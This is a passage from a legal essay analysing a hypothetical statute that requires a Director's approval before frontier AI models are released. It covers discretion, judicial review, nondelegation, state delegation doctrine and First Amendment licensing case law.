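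In the 1980s, Los Angeles gave a developer a building permit for a 26-storey office tower without studying its environmental effects. In *Friends of Westwood, Inc. v. City of Los Angeles*, Justice Johnson (1987) asked whether the approval process let the city "shape the project in any way" that could address concerns an environmental study might raise. If the developer could legally compel approval without such changes, the permit was ministerial. The city had imposed conditions and modifications and waived other requirements. The court found it reasonably probable that the neighbours would win at trial and reversed the denial of a preliminary injunction.

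The city had classed all building permits as ministerial. Johnson looked instead at the powers officials had in deciding whether to issue the permit, and legislative history supported this approach. An early draft of the exemption listed building permits as ministerial, but legislators removed them from the list. The bill's author later explained that some local ordinances allowed officials to demand substantial design changes or refuse a permit.

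Justice Corrigan took this further in *Protecting Our Water and Environmental Resources v. County of Stanislaus* (2020). Stanislaus County treated almost all permits for new water wells as ministerial unless the applicant wanted an exception from the rules. One rule required an "adequate" distance between a well and any source of contamination. The suggested distances included 100 feet from a watertight septic tank, but the county could require more or accept less.

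The California Supreme Court held that a permit was discretionary when the county had to make that judgment. If no source of contamination was nearby, the rule did not apply and the permit might be ministerial. The county therefore could not class every permit as ministerial, nor could the challengers have them all classed as discretionary.

For an approval to be discretionary under CEQA, the official's judgment must also concern environmental effects. Corrigan cited a case in which a city could review a building's appearance but could not address its environmental effects, and the approval counted as ministerial. The power to delay an approval or attach conditions to it does not always make it discretionary either. Walker (2010) describes a Palo Alto demolition permit that remained ministerial although the city could delay it and had attached conditions, some by agreement with the parties.

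An AI approval law could produce the same mixture. Suppose Congress required the Director to approve any model that passed a listed test, as long as the developer adequately protected the model's weights. The Director would have to judge the security of a company that kept its weights secret. But if a developer planned to publish its weights, the Director might not need to make that judgment, and the approval could be ministerial.

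These cases should be applied carefully outside California. CEQA courts resolve doubts in favour of calling a project discretionary because the statute aims to protect the environment. A federal court reading an AI statute would have no such instruction. The California officials were also applying ordinances that contained standards. If a clause gave no test, a court would have to decide what the Director may consider before it could decide whether a particular application called for judgment.

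### Which reading of the sample clause is stronger

The "shall" in the sample clause forbids developers to deploy a model without approval and imposes no duty on the Director, so it helps the developer less than the word helped Hoban. The developer's best argument starts from its freedom to release a model before Congress acted. Congress took that freedom away only from people without an approval, and it did not require them to prove anything to get one. When Congress wants an official to choose, it can say so, as it did when it let the Secretary of Commerce waive radio regulations "in his discretion". In *Intercity*, the federal precedent closest to this clause, the court would not infer a power to refuse even for interference, the problem Congress was trying to reduce. The developer could add that most of the "approve" cases were about public contracts, elections and appointments, and that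 courts should read a law restricting private business more narrowly.

The Director would answer that an approval nobody can withhold only acknowledges a filing, and that Congress could have required registration or notice if that was all it wanted. The California presumption covers any officer whose approval completes "the act of another", and its terms do not limit it to public spending. If approval were automatic and the statute had no operating rules like those in the 1912 Act, the statute would not restrict a developer, however dangerous its model.

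The Director has the better argument on whether approval can be refused. The ordinary meaning of "approval" supports a power to refuse, and the *Intercity* court's reasoning depends on rules and a committee report that the sample statute lacks. A comparable report describing approval as compulsory would make the case much closer. So would a list of conditions for developers to meet, since a court could then treat approval as confirmation that a developer had met the conditions.

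The Director would therefore probably defeat a request for mandamus ordering approval, but the missing insurance might still be an unlawful reason to refuse. The North Carolina court protected the school board's refusal only because the board had not acted arbitrarily, and the California cases show that an official can have discretion over one aspect of a project and none over another. The developer would do better to concede that the Director may refuse some models and argue that the Director may not consider insurance.

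## Can a court review a refusal when there is no standard to apply?

A developer that concedes the Director's power to refuse can still argue that the Director used it unlawfully. It would normally sue under the APA, which has two exceptions to judicial review. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion*, the first applies when a statute shows that Congress intended to prevent review. Congress wrote such an exclusion into the export-control statute, but the sample clause has none. The Director would therefore have to rely on the second exception, for action "committed to agency discretion by law".

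That wording is puzzling, because the APA also requires courts to set aside agency action that is an "abuse of discretion". If the exception covered every discretionary decision, no court could find an abuse. The Supreme Court has defined the exception's limits in cases about a highway, the drugs used in lethal injections, the firing of a CIA technician and the habitat of an endangered frog.

### *Overton Park* and "no law to apply"

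In 1969 the Secretary of Transportation gave final approval to a six-lane highway through Overton Park in Memphis. The road would destroy 26 of the park's 342 acres and separate the zoo from the rest of the park. Congress had provided that the Secretary "shall not approve" a project on parkland unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative and the plan did everything possible to limit the harm. He approved the road without explaining how it met those conditions, and local residents and conservation groups sued.

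The government argued that his decision fell within the exception. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), Justice Marshall disagreed. He called the exception very narrow and limited it to statutes so broad that a court has "no law to apply", a phrase from the Senate report on the APA.

The government also argued that the word "prudent" let the Secretary weigh parkland against cost and disruption as he saw fit. Marshall replied that a park would nearly always be the cheapest and least disruptive route, since the public already owns the land and no one lives there. If those factors counted as much as preserving parks, the statutes would be pointless. He concluded that Congress wanted parks to come first.

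### *Heckler v. Chaney* and refusals to act

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners whom Oklahoma and Texas planned to execute by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs that it had approved only for medical purposes. They said that nobody had tested the drugs for executions and that untrained staff might cause painful deaths. The FDA refused. An appeals court held that the refusal was an abuse of discretion, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed.

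Justice Rehnquist wrote that a court cannot review a decision if the statute gives it "no meaningful standard against which to judge" the agency's discretion, because the court cannot then tell whether the agency abused that discretion. He added a presumption that courts may not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, unless Congress has given the agency guidelines on enforcement. He reasoned that agencies have to choose where to spend limited resources, that prosecutors have long had a similar freedom, and that an agency generally does not use coercive power over anyone's liberty or property when it declines to act.

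The Director might argue, though weakly, that refusing approval is also inaction, since the statute itself forbids the release and the Director only leaves the ban in place. But the refusal stops a developer from releasing its own product, and the APA lists the denial of a licence as agency action. Rehnquist also contrasted refusals to enforce with the approval in *Overton Park*, although he noted that the highway statutes had set clear guidelines. The developer would probably avoid the presumption but would still have to show that the sample clause gives a court some standard.

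The presumption would be a bigger obstacle for outsiders. If a developer released a model without approval and the Director did nothing, a competitor or citizen probably could not make the Director act. Adding review criteria to the statute would not change this. Rehnquist considered the drug statute's approval requirement irrelevant to whether the FDA had to act against violations. Congress would instead have to limit the Director's discretion over enforcement, as it did in a union election law that required the Secretary of Labor to sue after finding probable cause of a violation.

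### *Webster v. Doe* and the word "deem"

The CIA had consistently rated one of its covert electronics technicians as excellent or outstanding. In January 1982 he told a security officer that he was gay. He denied disclosing classified information to his partners, and a polygraph officer told him the tests indicated he was truthful. The agency nevertheless decided he was a security threat, declined to explain the danger and dismissed him. The National Security Act let the Director of Central Intelligence dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it "necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States".

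In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the APA did not allow review of the CIA's dismissal of a technician. The National Security Act let the CIA's Director dismiss employees whenever he "deem[ed]" it necessary or advisable, so the test was what he believed, and a court could hardly check that without cross-examining him about national security. The Act's broader purpose of protecting intelligence sources also weighed against review. The technician could still pursue his constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly excluded them. A developer refused approval could likewise bring constitutional claims even if the exception blocked its other arguments.

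Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought that "no law to apply" could not explain the result. He pointed out that even this statute did not allow the Director to fire someone out of spite or to give the job to a cousin. He read the exception as covering the kinds of decision that courts have traditionally declined to review, whether or not a standard exists. He would have barred the technician's entire suit, but his approach could help a refused developer, since courts were already reviewing refusals of bank charters.

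### *Weyerhaeuser* and the narrow reading

The exception came up again after the Fish and Wildlife Service designated 1,544 acres in Louisiana as critical habitat for the dusky gopher frog. Nobody had seen the frog there since 1965. According to a report the Service commissioned, the designation could cost the landowners up to $33.9 million in lost development. Under the statute, the Secretary of the Interior "may exclude" an area if the benefits of excluding it outweigh the benefits of including it. The Service declined to exclude the site, and the lower courts held that they could not review that choice.

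In *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court held 8-0 that courts could review the decision. The word "may" gave the Secretary discretion, but the statute also required him to consider the economic impact, so a court could ask whether the Service had weighed the costs and benefits properly. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Court, noted that it had applied the exception in only a few cases, mostly about decisions that courts had traditionally left alone, such as how an agency divides a lump sum from Congress. He contrasted these with orders affecting a private party's rights, which courts review much more routinely.

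An AI statute that listed factors for the Director to consider would therefore probably allow review, even if it set no threshold. The sample clause is a harder case, because the routine dispute Roberts described was about a standard "set forth in the statute".

The developer still has the better argument for review. The clause does not contain "deem" or "in his discretion", and it directly restricts what a private company may do with its own product. The closest precedent is probably *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the bank-charter case in which the U.S. Supreme Court said that the Comptroller's refusal was "unquestionably" reviewable although the charter sections did not mention the ground he gave. However, the Comptroller did not dispute reviewability, and the Court had not yet adopted the *Heckler* test. If Congress let the Director refuse any release that the Director "deems" contrary to national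 security, the statute would look much more like the one in *Webster*.

### Where a court could find a standard

*Overton Park* shows that a court can derive a standard from a statute's purpose. In the sample statute, the best evidence of purpose may be the definition of a covered model. If Congress defined covered models by their ability to help someone build a weapon, a court could infer that it wanted to prevent that harm. The Director would then have to explain how insurance, which mainly compensates victims afterwards, helps to prevent it. A definition based only on computing power would be weaker evidence of purpose. Neither definition would specify how safe a model had to be, so a court could more easily use this kind of standard to reject irrelevant reasons than to decide close cases.

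An agency can also bind itself through its own regulations. In *Webster*, the government conceded that a court could review the CIA's failure to follow its regulations. This did not help the technician, because the regulations allowed the Director to dismiss people "without regard to any suggested procedural steps". The prisoners in *Heckler* had relied on an FDA policy statement that the agency was "obligated" to investigate some unapproved uses of drugs. The Court gave the statement little weight because it was vague, belonged to a rule that the FDA never adopted and conflicted with a formal rule in which the FDA claimed unreviewable discretion. A developer could enforce a binding regulation that set a pass mark, but might not be able to enforce draft guidance with a disclaimer.

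In *Camp v. Pitts*, the Supreme Court treated the refusal as depending on whether the finding about need was sound. The standard may have come from the Comptrollers' past practice of weighing local need. It could also have come from the factors that Congress listed in 1935, though the Court did not mention them.

The first developer refused under a new AI law would have no earlier decisions to compare its case with. Later applicants could point to models the Director had approved, but the Director may be able to explain the difference. The appeals court in *Heckler* thought the FDA was irrational partly because it had regulated drugs for euthanizing animals. Rehnquist noted the agency's answer that the manufacturers had intended those drugs for that use.

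The Director also has to give reasons. Marshall pointed out in a separate opinion in *Heckler* that the APA requires an agency to explain its denial of a written application. Giving reasons does not by itself make a decision reviewable, since the FDA gave the prisoners reasons and still won. But if a court can review the refusal, the Director's reasons will give it a specific claim to check. In the sample case, the court could ask whether the developer was uninsured, whether the Director considered other ways to pay victims, and whether the Director had approved uninsured competitors.

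Even without a standard for judging discretion, a court may be able to review a claim that the Director exceeded the powers granted by statute. Rehnquist wrote that a court can at least decide that question when an agency does act. The developer would therefore do better to argue that the Director exceeded the discretion to refuse, in Rogers's sense, by inventing a new condition for approval than to argue that the Director abused that discretion. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), a court would interpret the Director's powers for itself instead of deferring to the Director's reading.

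### *Camp v. Pitts* and the usual remedy

The organizers of the Hartsville bank applied to the Comptroller in 1967. He refused them in a brief letter, saying only that the factors supporting a new bank were "not favorable". They asked him to reconsider, and after another field examination he refused again. He said he could not reach a favorable conclusion on need and listed the deposits of five local institutions, which ranged from $5.4 million to $12.8 million. The district court upheld the refusal.

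The appeals court found the explanation too unclear to review. It ordered a trial at which the organizers would present their evidence, any opponents would answer, and the district judge would make new findings of fact. In *Camp v. Pitts*, the Supreme Court rejected that plan. Neither the bank statute nor the APA required a formal hearing or formal findings, so the judge had to work from the record the Comptroller already had. If the explanation was inadequate, the court could ask for further explanation through affidavits or testimony.

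The Comptroller had at least made his main reason clear: Hartsville did not need another bank. The Court held that the refusal had to "stand or fall" on that finding. If the record did not support it, the reviewing court had to cancel the refusal and return the application to the Comptroller. It could not decide for itself that Hartsville should have another bank.

The rule gives the developer in the sample case one clear advantage. The Director, who refused approval because of insurance, could not defend the refusal in court by raising a new concern about cybersecurity. In *Overton Park* the Court had already rejected affidavits written for the lawsuit as an inadequate basis for review. It let the lower court question the officials because they had made no findings when they decided.

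If the developer won, the court would send the application back to the Director, who could then consider cybersecurity. The court could forbid a second refusal over insurance if it had held that ground unlawful. It would not order approval while the Director still had issues to decide.

### When the Director does not decide

The Director could also leave the application unanswered. The APA lets a court compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The leading case on that power is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Congress had told the Secretary of the Interior to keep certain areas of federal land fit for preservation as wilderness, and environmental groups said that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage them.

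Justice Scalia, for a unanimous Court, held that a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. The law required the Bureau to protect the land but let it choose how. He illustrated the rule with a 1996 law that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to write certain regulations. If the Commission missed the deadline, a court could order it to issue the regulations promptly but could not dictate their content.

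A decision on one developer's application is a discrete action, and the APA requires it by obliging agencies to decide licence applications within a reasonable time. A court could therefore order the Director to decide, perhaps by a fixed date, but not to approve the model. A general complaint that the Director's office was too slow would fail, because the Court refused to let judges supervise whole programmes. The developer would have an even weaker case under de facto licensing, since a delay cannot be unreasonable if no law requires the action.

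A Director under pressure from a court might refuse approval. Scalia distinguished a failure to act from a denial, which he described as the agency's act of saying no. A refusal ends the developer's claim about delay, and the developer then has to start a new argument about the refusal.

Slow review is a serious problem for a product that may be outdated within months. The Hartsville organizers were still in court in 1973, about six years after they applied. The Utah groups sued in 1999 and lost in 2004. Few cases reach the Supreme Court, but even if a developer wins quickly in a lower court, its model could be uncompetitive by the time the Director makes a new decision.

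Courts can move faster when someone wants to stop a project. In *Overton Park*, the Supreme Court halted construction while it considered the case and decided it less than two months after argument. A similar order would do little for the developer, because if a court suspended the Director's refusal, the developer would still have no approval and the statute would still forbid the release.

Winning may therefore help the developer mainly with its next model, which the Director could not refuse for the same unlawful reason. A developer in a hurry might buy the insurance even if it expected to win in court, and then no judge would decide whether the Director could demand insurance.

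## Can a legislature grant a licensing power without standards?

A developer denied approval could also challenge the statute itself, arguing that Congress gave the Director a decision that only Congress may make. The Supreme Court has accepted that argument against just two federal statutes, both in 1935. Some state courts are much more receptive to it.

### The intelligible-principle test

The Constitution gives Congress all federal legislative power, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not pass that power on. It can still leave officials a good deal of judgment in carrying out its laws, as long as it gives them what the Supreme Court calls an "intelligible principle" to follow.

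The phrase "intelligible principle" comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had set a tariff of four cents a pound on barium dioxide and let the President change it by up to half to offset differences between production costs at home and abroad. The Court upheld the law because Congress had told the President what the changes should achieve.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) states the current test. Congress must make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of the agency's authority. Courts and the public must also be able to tell whether the agency has followed the law.

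### The two statutes that failed in 1935

Both decisions concerned the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. One section let the President ban interstate shipments of oil that producers had pumped beyond state quotas. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court struck down that section because Congress had not said when he should impose the ban. Chief Justice Hughes looked for guidance in the Act's opening declaration of policy and found only broad economic aims. Justice Cardozo, the sole dissenter, thought those aims were enough because Congress had identified the one thing the President could prohibit.

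*A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* concerned the President's power under the National Industrial Recovery Act to approve "codes of fair competition" that trade groups proposed for their industries. A code became law once the President approved it, and he could attach conditions of his own. A jury had convicted the Schechter brothers, who ran poultry slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, of breaking the code for their trade. All nine Justices held the approval power unconstitutional. The Act did require a few findings, such as that a code would not promote monopoly, but the Court thought they left the President almost free to govern the country's industries as he liked.

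A developer challenging the sample clause would probably rely more on *Panama Refining* than on *Schechter*. The Director's power covers one kind of product, which makes it far narrower than the power in *Schechter*, but the power over oil in *Panama Refining* was narrow too, and the Court still struck it down.

### Why vaguer-sounding standards survived

The Court upheld a very loose licensing standard eight years later, in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had decided to refuse licences to radio stations whose contracts gave the national networks too much control over them. Some contracts, for example, barred a station from carrying another network's programmes. The networks argued that if the "public interest" standard allowed such rules, it was too vague to be constitutional.

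Justice Frankfurter disagreed, writing that the phrase took its meaning from its context and from the statute's purpose and other requirements, and so did not refer to the public's welfare in general. Congress wanted the country to make good use of a limited number of frequencies, and the Commission had to judge licences with that in mind.

The phrase "public interest, convenience, or necessity" did little to help broadcasters predict a decision, but it was wording the Court could interpret. The judge in *Zenith* had found no comparable wording in the 1912 Act. The Court used similar reasoning to uphold powers to set "just and reasonable" prices and to stop corporate structures from distributing voting power "unfairly or inequitably".

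In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the statute required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". Justice Scalia read "requisite" to mean neither stricter nor looser than necessary, and upheld the law. He added that Congress must give more guidance as the power it delegates grows. Congress could let the EPA define "country elevators", a type of grain store, without guidance, but it had to give substantial guidance on air standards that affected the whole economy. A power to keep any frontier model off the market is much closer to the power to set those air standards.

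The appeals court in *Whitman* thought the EPA could make the statute constitutional by interpreting its own powers more narrowly. Scalia rejected this because an agency that chose its own limits would be exercising the power that Congress was not allowed to give it. Congress has to set the limit itself, so the Director could not make the sample clause constitutional by publishing a strict and sensible safety test, though such a test might help a developer challenge a refusal.

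### *FCC v. Consumers' Research*

Telephone companies pay into a federal fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the FCC sets the share of revenue they must contribute. The statute sets no rate or cap and requires only that contributions be "sufficient" to support the programmes. For the first quarter of 2022 the FCC proposed 25.2 percent. Consumers' Research, a non-profit, asked for a rate of zero, arguing that the scheme was unconstitutional, and won in a federal appeals court.

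The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, read "sufficient" as setting both a minimum and a maximum. She wrote that if you asked a friend to order enough food for five people, you would not expect 500 boxes of pizza. She found that the statute also defined what the money had to be sufficient for, because it listed the beneficiaries and required services to be affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already in use by most residential customers.

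The statute told the FCC only to "consider" some of those criteria, but Kagan treated them as mandatory. She also said that courts should read statutes, where possible, to comply with the Constitution. That approach would help the government defend a law that merely listed factors for the Director to consider.

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, called the contributions a tax and said that Congress had to set the rate, or at least cap the total. He pointed out that the rate had risen from less than 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent without any change in the statute. He accused the majority of rewriting the law, noting that the FCC had long said it did not have to satisfy every criterion.

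Gorsuch's dissent would also be a problem for an AI approval law, even though approval is not a tax. He wrote that Congress must give far more detailed instructions when it lets an agency regulate an entire industry. He accepted that "public interest" and "just and reasonable" can guide officials in fields where the words have an established meaning, such as broadcast licensing or utility prices, but not that they can do so in every field. Scientists are still working out how to evaluate frontier models, so even a clause that let the Director approve "safe" models might not satisfy him.

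### Decisions since 2025

In August 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled on a 2020 statute that resembles the sample clause even more closely. It requires the production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, to fall 85 percent by 2036. No one may produce or import them without allowances from the EPA. Congress fixed the total for each period but did not say which companies should get the allowances, telling the EPA only to run the programme "in accordance with" the law. The EPA divided the allowances by past market share. Choice Refrigerants, a small company, argued that Congress had given the agency unlimited power to choose who received them.

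Pan (2025) upheld the law for a unanimous court in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Pan reasoned that phasing down an industry's output naturally means cutting the shares of the companies already in it. Congress had also modelled the law on earlier programmes for other refrigerants, in which the EPA had allocated allowances by market share. Choice objected that the EPA could abandon this method at any time. Pan answered that the company could challenge a new method if the EPA adopted one.

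The court thus found a principle that Congress had never written down. The sample clause gives a court less basis for finding one, because it has no total set by Congress and no earlier programme to copy. Pan also called the division of allowances a technical issue. It would be hard to describe a decision on whether the public may use a new AI model at all in the same way.

The Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA* records that the Supreme Court declined on 22 June 2026 to hear Choice's appeal. The denial left the ruling in place, but it does not mean that the Justices agreed with Pan. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026) noted that a win for Choice could have revived the nondelegation doctrine.

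The U.S. Supreme Court seems to prefer reading a statute narrowly to striking it down. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), it held that an emergency-powers law did not authorize the tariffs President Trump had imposed under it. In his concurrence, Justice Gorsuch defended the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear wording before concluding that Congress delegated a decision of great economic and political importance. Zaring (2026) argues in *Nondelegation in Winter (Again)* that the Court has kept the old nondelegation test and will look for other ways to enforce the separation of powers. If he is right, a narrow reading of the clause is a greater risk to the Director than a challenge to its validity.

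An AI law might give private testing companies a role in approval, which raises a separate problem. *Consumers' Research* allows private parties to make recommendations as long as an agency keeps the final decision. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that Congress could not let a private corporation enforce the rules of horse racing. A law that let a private tester veto a release, with no appeal to the Director, would be at serious risk of being struck down.

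### Stricter rules in the states

The federal nondelegation doctrine applies only to Congress. States also pass frontier AI laws, and their legislatures must follow the delegation rules in their own constitutions.

Florida let its governor and cabinet designate "areas of critical state concern," where the state could control development. An area qualified if, for example, it contained environmental or historical resources of regional or statewide importance. The governor and cabinet designated the Florida Keys, and landowners sued. The Florida Supreme Court struck down the power to designate in *Askew v. Cross Key Waterways* (1978). According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Askew v. Cross Key Waterways* (1979), the court held that the criteria did not set priorities among competing areas and resources, so officials were making basic choices that belonged to the legislature.

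Florida's law granted more than a bare power of designation, and it still failed. A state AI law modelled on the EU's list of factors, with no threshold or ranking, could fail in Florida for the same reason. A federal court would probably uphold such a list if Congress enacted it. Florida's legislature could fix the problem by making the choice itself, as it did in 1979 when it designated the Florida Keys by statute.

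In *Packer Collegiate Institute v. University of the State of New York* (1948), New York's highest court struck down a licensing law that had no criteria. The law prohibited certain private schools from operating unless they registered under regulations that the Board of Regents, the state's education authority, would write. The court objected that the legislature had not said what a school had to show, or even what the regulations should cover. New York courts have since accepted some very general standards, but *Packer* would still be a strong precedent against an approval requirement with none. An approval clause without criteria would be more vulnerable to being struck down if added to the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, than if it were in a federal statute.

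### *Yick Wo* and unequal refusals

An open-ended power also lets officials discriminate. In 1880 San Francisco made it a crime to run a laundry in a wooden building without consent from its board of supervisors. The ordinance did not say when the board should consent. Yick Wo, a Chinese immigrant, had run his laundry for 22 years and had certificates from the fire wardens and the health officer. The board refused him and about 200 other Chinese applicants, and granted all but one of about 80 applications from people who were not Chinese.

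In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Yick Wo's release from jail. It criticized the ordinance for giving the board "naked and arbitrary power", but it also relied on how the board had used that power. The city offered no reason for the pattern in the board's decisions, and the Court concluded that the only explanation was hostility to the applicants' race and nationality.

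A licensing power without standards is not always unconstitutional. In *Lieberman v. Van de Carr* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld a New York City rule that required a permit from the board of health to sell milk, although the rule listed no grounds for refusing one. The Court would not presume that the board would act arbitrarily.

The developer in the sample case would therefore need evidence about other applicants. Approvals of uninsured competitors would support a claim of unequal treatment, but courts usually accept any rational explanation for a distinction between businesses. A refusal based on race or nationality would face much stricter review. Mark and Scher think that restrictions on model releases are unlikely to raise equal-protection problems and that due-process concerns are negligible, though they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when, which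 a bare clause does not do. Due process protects a licence applicant mainly when the law entitles it to the licence, so a developer with no criteria to satisfy may also have a weaker claim to a hearing.

### Would the sample clause survive?

A federal court would probably uphold the clause by reading a purpose into it. The court could find the intelligible principle in the definition of a covered model, which could also give it a standard for reviewing a refusal. A definition aimed at weapons, for example, would give the Director a policy to follow and a limit to stay within, much as Frankfurter found for radio licences.

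A definition based only on computing power would make the clause harder to uphold, because it would not identify the harm Congress wanted to prevent. The statutes that the majority in *Consumers' Research* listed as valid all contained at least a phrase such as "public interest", and the sample clause has no such phrase. The developer's argument from *Panama Refining* would then be serious.

The government would probably add that the clause concerns national security. Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately in *Consumers' Research* that the nondelegation doctrine plays a more limited role in that area because the President has constitutional powers of his own. He also cited a 1790 law that let officials license "any proper person" to trade with Native American tribes. No other Justice joined his opinion. A court also might not accept that licensing a commercial chatbot concerns national security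 just because the government says so.

This defence would make it harder for the government to avoid judicial review. The government would have to tell the court what purpose limits the Director to satisfy the intelligible-principle test, while also arguing that the refusal is committed to agency discretion because there is no law to apply. *Webster v. Doe* suggests that a statute can support both arguments when it contains a standard that judges feel unable to apply, such as the "interests of the United States", but the sample clause contains no such standard.

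A court could also avoid the constitutional problem by holding, as the judge in *Zenith* did, that the official had no discretion. That reading is less likely here, since a power to approve ordinarily includes a power to refuse.

In *IGas*, Pan said that if the power to allocate allowances were invalid, the ban on producing refrigerants without them would be invalid too, because Congress would not have wanted a ban with no way to get permission. By the same reasoning, a court that struck down the clause letting the Director approve models would also end the ban on unapproved releases, and developers could deploy any model they liked. Judges who feared that outcome would have a strong reason to interpret the clause narrowly instead. The developer could therefore raise the constitutional objection mainly to persuade the court to read the clause as letting the Director refuse a dangerous model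 but not an uninsured one.

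## Does free-speech law require standards for licensing AI models?

Congress can let an agency license radio stations in the "public interest" without breaching the nondelegation doctrine. But in a 1988 case about a mayor's power over permits for newspaper vending boxes, the Supreme Court treated the same phrase as no real limit on his discretion. Radio is speech too, but Justice Frankfurter rejected the networks' free-speech claim in *National Broadcasting Co.* because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. The Director could not rely on that reason because there is no similar shortage for AI models.

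A licensing requirement for speech is a prior restraint, a rule that forbids speech before it happens, and courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Giving officials open discretion over licences makes the restraint worse. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a case about encryption software, Judge Betty Fletcher explained that such schemes encourage self-censorship and hide abuses of power. A speaker who needs an official's permission may avoid annoying that official, even if the official is fair. If the official refuses out of dislike for the speaker's views, a court has no criteria for judging the refusal.

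### Parades, newspaper boxes and films

In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a licence for speech needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards". It reversed the conviction of the Reverend Fred Shuttlesworth, who had helped lead 52 Black marchers through Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963 without a parade permit and been sentenced to 90 days' hard labour. The city commission could refuse a permit whenever it thought that public welfare, good order, morals or convenience, among other things, required it.

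Alabama's highest court had tried to save the ordinance by reading it as a traffic rule. The Supreme Court thought this came too late, because city officials in 1963 had plainly claimed the power to refuse permits as they liked. Shuttlesworth had been free to ignore the permit requirement and march, but the Court treated defiance of a court order differently. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), it had upheld contempt convictions against eight ministers, including Shuttlesworth and Martin Luther King Jr., for defying an injunction against the same protests. A developer that released a model in defiance of an invalid approval law might therefore escape punishment, but not if the government had first obtained a court order against the release.

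*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) concerned annual permits for newspaper boxes on city property in Ohio. The mayor had to give reasons for refusing a permit, and he could add any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". The newspaper sued without applying for a permit. The Supreme Court, by four votes to three, let it challenge the ordinance on its face, because a newspaper that needs the mayor's goodwill every year may soften its coverage even if he never refuses a permit. The Court struck down his power to refuse permits and to add terms.

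The Court refused to assume, as the city had asked, that the mayor would act in good faith. It accepted only limits made explicit by the text, a binding interpretation or well-established practice. The Director could therefore supply the missing standards by issuing a binding regulation that set a strict test, a remedy that *Whitman* rules out under the nondelegation doctrine. Guidance that the Director was free to ignore probably would not be enough.

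*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) set procedural requirements for film censorship. A Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without first submitting it to the state censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Court reversed his conviction because the scheme made exhibitors wait too long and left them to challenge bans. It held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, go to court to stop a film and prove there that the law does not protect it, and allow for a prompt judicial decision. Later Justices disagreed about whether every licensing body must start the lawsuit itself. Some would excuse it where applicants have good reason to sue on their own. A company with a costly model waiting for release would surely have such a reason.

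The Court applied a lighter rule in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required a permit for park events with more than fifty people, and organizers of rallies for legalizing marijuana objected that the ordinance lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. Justice Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that those safeguards are for censors who judge content, while Chicago was only managing the use of its parks. The ordinance still needed adequate standards that a court could enforce, and it passed because it listed the grounds for refusal and set a deadline of 14 days, which officials could extend to 28. One listed ground was failure to provide a required insurance certificate, so the Director's reason for refusing approval might have been acceptable if someone had written it down beforehand.

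### *Bernstein* and the licence to publish Snuffle

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper and in source code, the version of a program that people write and can read. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish, it told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence even for the paper. It withdrew its claim over the paper only after he sued.

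President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996. Under the new rules, putting encryption software on the internet could count as exporting it, which required a licence. Officials decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could appeal within the department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time", but they could not go to court.

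That wording would probably satisfy the intelligible-principle test, but Fletcher called it "little better than no constraint at all". She found that the absence of deadlines and judicial review also broke *Freedman*'s rules, and added that judicial review would have been largely meaningless without limits on the officials' discretion. The government did not argue that publication would directly and immediately endanger the nation, which is the narrow ground on which a court may allow a prior restraint for national security.

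The harder question was whether software is expression. Bernstein supplied statements from cryptographers who used source code to explain ideas, much as economists use graphs. The government offered no contrary evidence but argued that code can also control a computer. Fletcher answered that a practical function does not remove constitutional protection. Snuffle was also a weak example of functional code, because it could not encrypt anything without a component that Bernstein had left out.

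The government also compared its rules to a building-permit law. A newspaper cannot challenge such a law on its face just because a mayor might use it to block a printing plant. The Court had said in *Lakewood* that these laws give officials only occasional chances to interfere with speech. Fletcher thought export licensing put scientists under "the censor's eye on a regular basis", and she cited evidence that software vendors were already keeping quiet about their complaints.

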